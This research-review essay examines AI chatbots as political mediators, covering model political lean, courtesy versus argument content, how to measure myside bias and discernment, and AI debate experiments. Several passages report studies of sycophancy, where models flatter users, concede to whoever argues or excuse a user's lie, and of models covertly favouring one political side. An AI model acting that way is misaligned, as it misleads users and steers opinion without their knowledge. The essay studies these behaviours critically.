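Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model was better at defending a position it already leaned towards. They acknowledge that there may also be fewer good, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. In that case a well-informed conversation would tend to move people the other way, and calling that movement bias would assume that the fair result is no movement. Social pressure is another possible explanation, because people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that feminism has gone too far, and ten minutes of conversation on the subject could make them more reluctant. The control group recorded a short monologue,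 so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this model's leanings from the effect of having a conversation.

The more practical reply is that nobody had told this chatbot to be neutral. GPT-4o brought in new evidence in 73 per cent of the conversations where it had no assigned position, whereas a mediator's prompt can forbid it to introduce its own arguments. An instruction to be neutral might have reduced the shift. The neutral chatbot in the defence study had one, and support for spending still fell, but not by enough to rule out chance, and that study had no group without a chatbot. GPT-4o has since been retired, and later models may lean less, or differently. One experiment on feminism also can't show how any of them would affect a debate about guns.

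### Which arguments impress the model

A mediator that questions unsupported claims must first judge which claims are unsupported. If the model often gets this wrong, it will question sound claims and let weak ones pass, however polite its wording.

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) compared how five professional annotators and four models judged 51 debates, some between a person and an AI and some between two AIs. They judged whether each argument had relevant reasons behind it, how convincing it was and who had won. On the questions about arguments, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between models and annotators ran from 0.0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The researchers call this near chance, which fits the lowest scores, but GPT-4o's best scores were moderate.

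The models' verdicts were also inconsistent with their own scoring. A model named the debater whose arguments it had given the most points as the winner only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the annotators. The models chose the second debater, an AI, in 62 per cent of cases, while the annotators did so in 37 per cent. The models may favour AI writing, or whoever comes second in a transcript. The annotators are an unreliable standard here too, because their agreement score on the winner was only 0.41.

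A stricter test uses arguments whose strength researchers have set in advance. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four earlier experiments on people. One experiment paired strong and weak arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal on the legal status of immigrants who arrived in the United States as children. A good judge should favour whichever side has the strong argument. Only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 partly did this on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act.

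In the two experiments that included argument ratings, the models' opinions also matched their ratings less closely than people's did. Pate and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but myside bias, where people rate arguments to fit the opinions they already hold, would also produce a close match. The models' failure to separate strong arguments from weak ones is better evidence of a weakness.

If a mediator's mistakes fell equally on Ruth and Dale, they would confuse the debate without steering it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mistakes fall on one side. The researchers rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org as conversations with a model, and ran nearly 150,000 more with simulated users. They recorded how often the model accepted or built on a user's argument.

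Models accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often. That could mean only that the models agreed with left-wing conclusions, so the researchers also assigned the same conclusion to users with different politics. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it gives the state more power. When the conclusion was the same, models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-leaning user's argument. They were also 9.1 points less likely to accept arguments from users who wrote with little knowledge than from users who wrote like experts, which may be reasonable. Whether a user relied on emotion, facts or questions mattered less.

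The version closest to mediation put both sides of a Debate.org debate into one conversation. The models chose the left-leaning debater in 61 per cent of comparisons that included one, and the right-leaning debater in 33 per cent. They chose the debater who had won the original human vote only 57 per cent of the time.

This is the best evidence that a model hearing two people can favour one of them for political reasons. But the simulated users showed their politics through their arguments, so the models may have been reacting to the arguments rather than the person. Human checkers assessed whether a sample of the arguments was of comparable quality, which makes it less likely that the models simply favoured better arguments. The models were also not told to mediate, and they stated their own positions, which many mediators may not do.

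Newer models have a different problem, in that they give way to whoever is arguing with them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 claims, such as that abortion should be decriminalised. A simulated user took opposite sides of each claim in separate conversations. When the user asked for the assistant's opinion, the median assistant took the user's side both times on 50 per cent of the claims. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, that rose to 79 per cent. Some assistants even conceded on vaccines, climate change and evolution.

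| Source | Models tested | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| de Wynter and Yuan | GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE, DeepSeek R1 | All outdated |
| Pate and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 4, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Mostly outdated and mostly small; Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, is the newest |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3-70B | All outdated |
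| Nogueira and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Grok 4.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick, Sabiá-4, Sabiazinho-4 | Many were current in spring 2026; newer models have since overtaken the leading ones |

One reason for caution is that these models are old, and the failures of GPT-4o or an 8-billion-parameter Qwen are weak evidence about the strongest models now available. Another is that models differ. When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored them on 95 per cent of claims, Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that training can reduce the problem.

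Training can also change a model's political lean. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on matching articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The copy trained on Wikipedia favoured left-leaning users over right-leaning ones by 13.1 points, while the copy trained on Grokipedia favoured right-leaning users by 1.2 points. Defenders can argue that a developer who finds a lean can correct it. Critics can reply that a developer could also introduce one, and that reading the mediator's prompt would not reveal it.

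### Flattery that passes for fairness

People seem to be poor at noticing an AI's bias when it agrees with them, so they might not catch a mediator that favors their side. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users too much. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. People saw chatbots that validated their beliefs as unbiased and chatbots that challenged their beliefs as highly biased.

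People were probably right that the disagreeable chatbots were biased, since those chatbots were designed to challenge them, but they missed the same bias in chatbots that took their side. The sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and made people more certain of them, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People still consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots.

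Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy, and found that the one-sided selection of facts changed people's opinions while validation increased their enjoyment. Frantzi and colleagues found something similar in their voice experiment. They counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it reinforced the user's view and either agreed or softened its disagreement until it no longer challenged anything. In sycophantic conversations, people felt that the AI was closer to their own view and more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than in other conversations. Only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy, so the comparison is weak. If both findings are right, a mediator's warmth may make people much less likely to notice which facts it has chosen, even if the warmth itself does little to change their minds.

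People also misjudge flattery in personal quarrels, which are closer to what a mediator deals with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which discusses this line of research, reports that participants found sycophantic and balanced answers equally neutral. In one example, a user had pretended to be unemployed for two years while dating a girlfriend, and the model replied that the user seemed to want to understand the relationship, in measured language that would not have alerted the user that it was excusing a lie.

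The best reply is that flattery is harder when two people share the conversation. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that sycophantic answers are less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A mediator has to address that other person. If it told Ruth that she was right about guns, Dale would read the message and object. Balance doesn't always reduce trust, either. In Song and colleagues' study, students trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the one that agreed with them.

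But a mediator can still flatter both people by praising their sincerity and questioning neither's argument, much as the accommodating strategy does. People can also see bias in a mediator that is neutral. In the defence study, some conservatives became confrontational with the neutral chatbot, apparently because it wouldn't agree with them. If a mediator correctly told Ruth that one of her claims had no evidence behind it, she might well call it biased. A developer who adjusted the prompt until nobody complained could end up with a mediator that never questioned anyone.

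### From one user to two disputants

None of the experiments that moved people's opinions towards one side used a mediator. In the studies by Wise, Song, Frantzi, Rathje and their colleagues, each conversation was between a chatbot and one person. Elbouanani and colleagues included two opponents but measured the model's reactions, not what either opponent came to believe. Their paper cites an analysis of 41,735 interactions on the social network X with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people call into public arguments. Grok mostly supplied information but sometimes acted as an arbiter of truth, an advocate or an adversary. The analysis covers real disputes, but an arbiter, unlike a mediator, rules on who is right, and the analysis did not examine whether Grok changed anyone's mind.

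Experiments with actual mediators have shown that the prompt affects the people who read or join a discussion. But when two student groups became more extreme with an AI that looked for common ground, they moved the way they already leaned, not in a direction the designers had chosen. No experiment has yet shown a mediator moving two opponents towards one side while both consider it fair.

The usual measure of polarisation, people's average distance from the middle of the scale, could miss a mediator steering people towards one side. Suppose Ruth starts at 7 on a seven-point scale and Dale at 1. If a mediator brings them to 6 and 2, each has moved one point towards the middle. If it leaves Ruth at 7 and brings Dale to 3, their average distance from the middle is the same, two points, but only Dale has moved. Researchers could detect the difference by reporting each side's movement separately,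 or by reporting the pair's average position, which stays at 4 in the first case and rises to 5 in the second.

A mediator may steer people less than a chatbot with a single user does, because it writes fewer words and each person sees how it treats the other. Dale has a motive to complain if it keeps returning to the safety of children, whereas someone chatting alone has no opponent to point out a slant. But he can complain only about what appears in the thread. If the mediator never raises his best argument, or requires evidence for his claims but not Ruth's without saying so, he may see nothing to complain about.

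## Does manner change views of arguments, or feelings about opponents?

Suppose a mediator gets Ruth to look again at Dale's point that criminals don't fill in forms. She might move towards his position on background checks, feel warmer towards him, or find the point itself stronger than before. Experimenters often measure opinions and feelings, and infer from them how people judge the argument.

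The four views differ most clearly on what would happen if a mediator kept the same arguments and changed only its manner. Supporters of cooperative mediators expect Ruth to rate a courteous version of Dale's argument higher than a curt one, and to like him better, though she may keep her opinion. On the information view, opinions should move by about the same amount in either manner because the facts are the same, but its supporters can allow that courtesy improves feelings. Deliberative theorists should expect little from manner alone, since politeness gives Ruth no new arguments, although it might keep her in the conversation long enough to hear more. Critics who fear steering expect people to trust a pleasant mediator and check its arguments less, so that weak arguments gain as much from a warm delivery as strong ones.

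### Arguing against people's firmest views

The closest test so far, Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI debate partners, not mediators. It reports two experiments from early 2025, one with 508 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and one with 527 who roughly matched the US population on age, gender and race. Participants marked their positions on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. The researchers then asked each person to write at least three sentences explaining their view on the issue where they were most extreme. This explanation opened a live chat with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now outdated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages.

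Chance decided which system prompt the model followed:

- **Unreceptive:** argue against the person's view, and avoid wording that signals openness to it
- **Receptive:** argue against it while hedging, acknowledging the person's view and avoiding flat negation (first experiment only)
- **Receptive with active listening:** do the same, and end each message by showing interest in the person's view, mainly through questions
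- **Control:** chat pleasantly about the person's experience with firefighters

The prompts listed particular kinds of wording, so the result did not depend on how the model interpreted "receptive". Software that scores text for receptive language confirmed that the prompts had worked, with the two receptive chatbots scoring 2.4 to 4.1 standard deviations higher than the other two. In the second experiment, people also felt far better listened to by the listening chatbot than by the unreceptive one (d = 3.50). Any lack of effect on other outcomes was therefore not due to people missing the difference in manner.

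The chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to opinions. Compared with the firefighter chat, the unreceptive chatbot reduced issue polarisation by d = 0.28 and the listening chatbot by d = 0.27. The table gives the listening chatbot's results for this and other outcomes, as values of d for both experiments combined.

| Outcome | Gain over the firefighter chat | Gain over the unreceptive chatbot |
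|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion on the issue | 0.27 | No detectable difference |
| Warmth towards people who disagree (thermometer) | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Kinder ratings of their character, such as how selfish or intelligent they are | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Willingness to talk with a person who disagrees | Not compared | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk with the same chatbot again | Not compared | 1.35 |

The thermometer figures imply that the unreceptive chatbot left people colder towards their opponents than a chat about firefighters did, by roughly 0.3. More than half of the difference between the listening and unreceptive chatbots on that measure therefore comes from the unreceptive one making people colder. The gains in willingness to talk could have the same explanation, because Hruschka and Appel compared those scores only with the unreceptive group's.

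The chatbot that was receptive but did not practise active listening fits this pattern. It scored higher than the unreceptive chatbot on warmth (d = 0.55) and ratings of character (d = 0.33), but was not detectably better than the firefighter chat on either measure. Courtesy alone may do little more than stop a political argument from making feelings worse, while the questions asked in active listening may add some further benefit. This reading is tentative because only one experiment included both versions.

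People also became more intellectually humble about the issue after talking with the listening chatbot (d = 0.26), although the comparison group is unclear from the paper's main text. In the second experiment, which measured humility before and after the chat, scores rose most with the listening chatbot and least with the unreceptive one. People with higher humility also tended to moderate their opinions more, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Manner might therefore influence opinions a little by making people humbler, but not enough for the listening chatbot to change opinions noticeably more than the others.

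Participants also wrote more receptive messages when the chatbot was receptive, by 0.61 compared with the unreceptive group. But when the researchers later asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, the groups' replies were similarly receptive.

Two things weaken the finding that opinions moved equally. In the first experiment, issue polarisation fell by similar amounts in all four groups, including the one that talked about firefighters, so the evidence that arguing had any effect depends on combining the two experiments. Also, although no difference between the two styles was detected, the results are consistent with one of up to about 0.2, and the whole effect of arguing with the chatbot was 0.27 or 0.28.

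### Did only the manner change?

The software checked the wording of the messages but could not check their arguments. A model that has to acknowledge someone's view in every message may also concede more of that view, and ending a message with a question leaves less room for evidence.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompting a model to change its tone can also change its verdicts. The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged the conflicts twice, once as the person involved had told the story and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the model assigned equal blame in both versions, and a higher score means it blamed people less when they told the story themselves. When the researchers simply told two models to be more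 receptive, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

If GPT-4o-mini did something similar, the listening chatbot argued a slightly weaker case than the unreceptive one but changed opinions as much, so its manner would have made up for what it conceded. Nobody has reported whether this happened. The two styles may have been equally persuasive for a simpler reason, which is that manner has little effect on opinions.

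An experiment with human persuaders avoids most of this problem. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) had trained canvassers talk by video with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration for about ten minutes each. The researchers randomised separately whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened in a high-quality, non-judgemental way. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy. Good listening gave people a better impression of the canvasser and made them process the conversation more, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

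Together with the chatbot experiments, this is fairly good evidence that courtesy affects how people see a speaker more than it affects their opinions. In Walter's study, a chatbot, paid human persuaders and a written list all drew on the same arguments and moved opinions by similar amounts, but only the chatbot improved some measures of feeling towards the other side. In their persuasion experiments, both Hackenburg and colleagues and Argyle and colleagues also found little sign that a sympathetic style moves opinions further, and in the American study this was generally true whatever view people started with.

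However, if people in the canvassing study thought harder about what a good listener told them, they may have judged the story differently and still ended up with the same opinion. Some could have found it more convincing and others less. The average shift in opinion would not show either change.

### Winning a debate or looking for common ground

Manner may matter more when people have an unfamiliar task. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) varied both which side people argued and how the AI argued back. GPT-5.1 played an outspoken acquaintance at a party, and participants had to argue against its position on a topic such as postal voting or oil drilling. Some participants defended their own view against an acquaintance who disagreed with them, while others played devil's advocate against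 one who shared their view.

In the debate version, the AI took an adversarial tone and kept trying to win. In the discussion version, it asked what it was missing and looked for common ground, though it did not have to concede. Of the 527 participants, 469 talked with the AI for a median of 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The main outcome was the gap between participants' ratings of people who agreed with them on the issue and people who didn't.

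When people defended their own view, the gap shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and by 0.27 after a discussion, with no detectable difference between the two. When they argued against their own view, discussion narrowed the gap more than debate did (d = 0.26). It also did better than debate, by about the same amount, on two measures of empathy and on support for democratic norms.

Zhu and colleagues expected a cooperative partner to make people feel safe enough to explore a position they disliked, and their results fit that. They add that a fluent AI defending someone's real opinion may discourage that person from reconsidering it. An AI trying to win would presumably discourage them more. But the discussion prompt changed the AI's goal as well as its tone. An AI looking for common ground will raise different points from one trying to win, so the discussion prompt's advantage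 may not come from manner alone.

An adversarial AI did no worse than a collaborative one with people defending their own views, as Ruth and Dale would be. This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's results on warmth. The difference may partly be because Hruschka and Appel's unreceptive chatbot was told to show no signs of openness throughout, whereas Zhu's AI ended every conversation, including debates, by commenting on the merits of the person's arguments, so it may not have seemed hostile even when debating. Each combination of side and style also had only about 120 people, which is too few to rule out a modest difference.

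People who defended their own view against the AI ended up less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay (d = 0.35). The finding is shaky, because few people wrote essays and 44 per cent of participants started with the highest possible score, which made a fall much easier to detect than a rise. The researchers also tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The comparison concerns the presence of an AI partner, not its manner. Still, the people in these conversations had become more favourable towards their opponents, so designers shouldn't assume that other democratic attitudes improve when feelings about opponents do.

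### Content can change feelings too

Content seems to affect people's feelings about opponents as well as their opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), people talked with a chatbot that spoke as a typical member of the other party. The chatbot wasn't a mediator, and its prompt did not tell it to persuade anyone. In one of the five studies, 679 Democrats each spent ten minutes either asking a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy, debating cats against dogs with another chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who had talked with the "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on a feeling thermometer, while both other groups rated them at 17.

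Friendliness doesn't explain this well. In a language model's ratings of the conversations, the Republican chatbot was about as friendly as the one that discussed cats and dogs, and slightly less empathetic. The largest difference was that the Republican chatbot said things that contradicted stereotypes of Republicans. Another of the studies showed how inaccurate Democrats' views of Republicans could be. Democrats underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying green products by about one and a half standard deviations, so they saw the average Republican as an opponent rather than a mild supporter.

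The scoring was exploratory, and no experiment varied friendliness while keeping the information fixed. In two later studies, the chatbot speaking for the other party was friendlier and more empathetic than the control, so its manner may have helped. But if the account is right, a mediator could make Ruth feel warmer towards Dale by telling her something true about gun owners that she didn't expect, and a designer would be wrong to credit the polite wording for the change.

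### What people think of the arguments themselves

Hruschka and Appel, like Zhu and colleagues, asked participants about their positions, their opponents and their own openness, but did not ask them to rate any arguments. The results are therefore only indirect evidence on whether courtesy makes people judge arguments more fairly. They do count against a very large effect, since people who came to find the other side's arguments much stronger would probably have changed their positions more than people who didn't.

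Studies of human speakers offer more direct evidence, and they suggest that hostility lowers ratings of arguments. In *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion*, Popan, Coursey and colleagues (2019) showed people online political exchanges that were civil or uncivil and contained strong or weak arguments. Incivility greatly reduced how much rational argument people saw in an exchange, even when its arguments were relatively strong. This supports the cooperative view, but people were rating whole exchanges. An exchange full of insults contains proportionally less reasoning, so a lower rating may be accurate.

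An older experiment varied the arguments less. Mutz (2007), in *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition*, found that incivility and close-up camera shots led viewers to see opposing views as less legitimate. According to a summary by graduate students, Wikisum's *Mutz*, two actors posing as candidates for Congress performed one script twice. In the uncivil version they rolled their eyes and interjected remarks such as "You have completely missed the point here!" Viewers rated the candidates and the strength of their arguments. In close-up, incivility widened the gap in both ratings between the candidate viewers agreed with and the one they didn't. At a more normal camera distance, incivility made no difference to either rating gap.

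Viewers of the uncivil close-up version also remembered more of the opposing candidate's arguments, though they thought less of them. Researchers who measured only recall would have concluded that rudeness helps.

It is unclear which camera distance an online dispute resembles. A thread shows no faces, so it might be more like the medium shot, where manner didn't matter, but Popan and colleagues found a large effect in text. In Mutz's experiment, ratings of the candidate and of the argument moved together, so viewers may have marked down the arguments simply because they disliked the person making them.

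The same difficulty affects studies in which courtesy raises ratings. In one part of their study, Isley and colleagues showed 200 people two replies telling someone that they had behaved badly in a personal conflict, one worded more receptively than the other. When the original reply came from a human commenter, the receptive version scored 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality. Readers also thought the person would be more likely to listen to it, and they were more willing to take their own problems to its writer. Ratings of the reply and its writer thus rose together, and "quality" covers tact as well as reasoning. *Conversational receptiveness*, by Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, similarly found that people saw receptive writers as better partners and their messages as more persuasive.

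Receptive wording helped much less when an AI had written the original reply. The gain was only 0.13 points, probably because the AI replies were already far more receptive than the human ones. AI mediators are also polite by default, so instructing them to be more courteous may help little. Most of the room for improvement is in what Ruth and Dale write to each other.

Ratings of persuasiveness also don't measure how much people change their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated a model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking with one that didn't. They rated extroverted and introverted versions of the model as equally persuasive. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) found statistically significant but very small effects of storytelling,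 emotion and hedging in arguments. Hedging is a main part of receptive wording, so this is a reason to expect modest gains from such wording.

One experiment with actual AI mediators, by Govers and colleagues, measured perceived argument strength, but readers seem to have rated the mediator's arguments rather than the debaters'.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could settle much of this by keeping the arguments the same and varying only the manner. They might write Dale's case against background checks in a few plain sentences and have a mediator restate it to people who share Ruth's view, in a courteous, plain or curt version. The result with the unreceptive chatbot shows why they would need the plain version. Without it, they couldn't tell whether a difference between the other two arose because courtesy had helped or because curtness had done harm.

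Giving a live model three different prompts would not keep the arguments the same. A safer method is to have the model reword a finished text, as Isley and colleagues did to make the human replies more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 98 per cent of cases. Rewording is more likely to drop an argument than to change the verdict, so people who don't know the study's purpose should list the arguments in each version and discard any set of versions whose arguments don't match.

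Participants would then answer separate questions about:

- the argument, such as how well the conclusion follows from the reasons given
- Dale, and separately the mediator, such as how warm they feel towards each
- the conclusion, meaning their own position on background checks

Someone who has just rated Dale warmly may feel obliged to be generous to his argument, so researchers should put the questions about him and his argument to different people, or vary their order. Even then, people might rate the argument highly only because the message was pleasant. To test for this, researchers can show the argument again later in a single neutral sentence, with no greeting, hedge or compliment. If people who had read the courteous version still rated that sentence higher than people who had not, courtesy would have changed their view of the argument. If they had rated only the original message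 higher, they were probably responding to the delivery.

Participants should have firm views on the issue, since people without them show little bias to begin with. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 between two versions, the researchers would need about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,200 for all three. Hruschka and Appel recruited about that many across their two experiments.

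Nobody can reply when the texts are fixed. In a live debate, Dale would reply differently to a courteous mediator than to a curt one, and Ruth would judge those replies too. A live version could follow, with the bare arguments rated at the end in the same way. If Ruth then rated Dale's argument higher, the fixed-text results would help researchers tell whether the mediator's manner had changed her judgement directly or had led Dale to make a better case.

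## When is a changed judgement a better one?

If a mediator gets Ruth to rate Dale's argument higher, she may now be judging it fairly, or she may have been right the first time. The change proves little by itself, because the same kind of conversation can lead people towards the truth or away from it. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Models that argued for the theories convinced people, as did models that argued against them.

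Researchers could call a change an improvement if it moves people toward moderate positions, reduces their myside bias, improves their discernment, makes their beliefs more accurate, or leads them to the view they would have reached through informed deliberation. A mediator can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### The middle position can be wrong

Many experiments on polarisation count movement towards the middle of an opinion scale as success. Researchers can measure this movement without deciding who is right. If Ruth and Dale are equally well informed and careful, their disagreement also gives each some reason to suspect a mistake, so moving closer together is sensible.

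Moderate opinion may also be closer to expert opinion. Burn-Murdoch reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that the most widely used chatbots all nudge people away from the most extreme positions and towards views that experts are more likely to hold. The analysis started from survey answers and seems to have measured which way the chatbots steered a conversation, not what real users came to believe.

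Moderate and expert opinion don't always coincide. Someone halfway between "vaccines cause autism" and "they don't" is wrong, and a mediator that brought a doctor and an anti-vaccine campaigner to that midpoint would mislead the doctor. A middle position can also be wrong on a question of values. In the American argument over slavery in 1850, immediate abolition was at one end, and the compromises in the middle left millions of people enslaved.

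The middle also depends on how the researcher writes the scale. Ruth wants a check on every private sale. If the scale runs from "no checks" to "checks on every sale", she is at 7. If it runs from "no checks" to "no private sales at all", she might be at 5, and look more moderate without having changed her mind. Walter told the bots to move people to the midpoint on Ukraine, which was the current level of support, so a vote in Congress could have changed the midpoint.

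People who moderate their views have not necessarily reasoned their way to the change. In *Beyond argumentation*, people who answered an AI's Socratic questions moderated their views without arguing any better.

### Less biased, or just more generous?

Myside bias is a better target in one respect, because people can reduce it without changing their opinion. Researchers can measure it without knowing who is right about guns, but they need arguments of equal quality for each side, which usually means testing the arguments beforehand on people without a strong view.

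Some of the bias may be reasonable, though, as Taber and Lodge allowed. A physicist who reads a neat argument for a perpetual-motion machine should suspect a flaw before she finds one, because she has excellent grounds for thinking such machines can't work. Similarly, what Ruth already knows can justify her in doubting a statistic that Dale quotes, but not in denying that his conclusion would follow if the statistic were true. Edwards and Smith asked their students to judge whether the conclusion followed.

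A bias score can also fall for a bad reason. Suppose Ruth reads a strong and a weak argument from each side and rates all four from 1 to 7. She gives her own side's strong argument 5.5 and its weak one 4.5, and gives the other side's 3.5 and 2.5. Her myside bias is the difference between the two sides' average ratings, 5 − 3 = 2. Her discernment is the difference between the average ratings of the strong and weak arguments, 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.

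Mediator X speaks warmly of everything Dale's side offers, and Ruth raises her ratings of both opposing arguments by a point. Mediator Y gets her to examine the reasoning, and she raises her rating of only the strong opposing argument and lowers her rating of the weak argument on her own side, each by a point.

| | Own strong | Own weak | Other strong | Other weak | Myside bias | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
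| Before | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After mediator X | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After mediator Y | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| After mediator Z | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

X and Y each halve Ruth's bias. X also leaves her with a higher average rating of opposing arguments (4, compared with 3.5 after Y), so X would look better in an experiment that measured only how much credit people gave the other side. But after X, Ruth gives a bad argument more credit than she did before, and only Y makes her better at telling good arguments from bad.

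Discernment can also mislead. Mediator Z persuades her to raise her rating of the strong argument on her own side and lower her rating of the weak one on Dale's. Her discernment rises to 2, as it did with Y, but her bias grows to 3 because she made only the changes that favoured her side. She could also double her discernment just by using more of the scale. If she moved every rating twice as far from her overall average of 4, the four ratings would be 7, 5, 3 and 1, giving a discernment of 2 and a bias of 4. Researchers therefore need to report both discernment and bias.

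They also need someone to decide which arguments are strong. That's easy with the neighbour who dislikes the death penalty, but much harder with the arguments campaigners really use, and a panel of experts may lean politically. One precaution is to recruit assessors from both sides and keep only the arguments whose strength they agree on.

### The missing test, and the nearest ones

No published experiment appears to have measured either myside bias or how well people tell strong arguments from weak ones after they have talked with an AI mediator. The closest studies test whether people can tell true news from false, which is a different skill, and their chatbots talked with one person at a time.

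*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the United States, India and Singapore, with about 2,200 people in the main analysis. The false items were genuine photographs with captions that misdescribed them. Some participants discussed an item with a chatbot that asked about the picture, caption, source and evidence before giving a verdict. Others got links, a written explanation or no correction.

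The chatbot improved discernment by d = 0.097 compared with no correction, a very small effect that had disappeared a week later. Links and written explanations had no detectable effect on discernment.

In this trial, discernment meant how accurately people rated each claim, averaged over the claims. If more of the claims are false than true, this average can rise because people have become more suspicious of everything. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims would stay the same if they marked everything down equally. The chatbot had also discussed the claims with people before they rated them, so a higher score could mean they remembered its verdict.

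*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) measured both whether a chatbot helped people judge news correctly and whether they learned to do so without it. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. With the chatbot's help, their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than before they consulted it. Their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start. The study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so boredom or fatigue may explain some of the fall, but there is no sign that the conversations taught people to judge for themselves.

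A program that teaches people to recognise bad reasoning would come closer to what mediator Y does. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that asks people for evidence, questions their hidden assumptions and rebuts arguments that are complete but flawed. Twenty people tried it and rated it above ordinary language models. Their ratings don't show whether they got better at spotting fallacies, since people can enjoy a tutor and learn little from it.

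### Disputes with a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often people get it right. This can reveal harm that opinion scores miss, such as the false claims that became more common when Hackenburg and colleagues' prompts made chatbots more persuasive. But it covers only part of most political disputes. Ruth and Dale could agree on every fact, including the hard question of whether background checks reduce shootings, and still disagree about whether a given reduction would justify the burden on gun buyers.

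The most useful experiments come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. These experiments test whether hearing both sides helps people overcome their existing beliefs, although neither setup includes a mediator and the person is a judge with no opponent.

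For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either copy. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

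| | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

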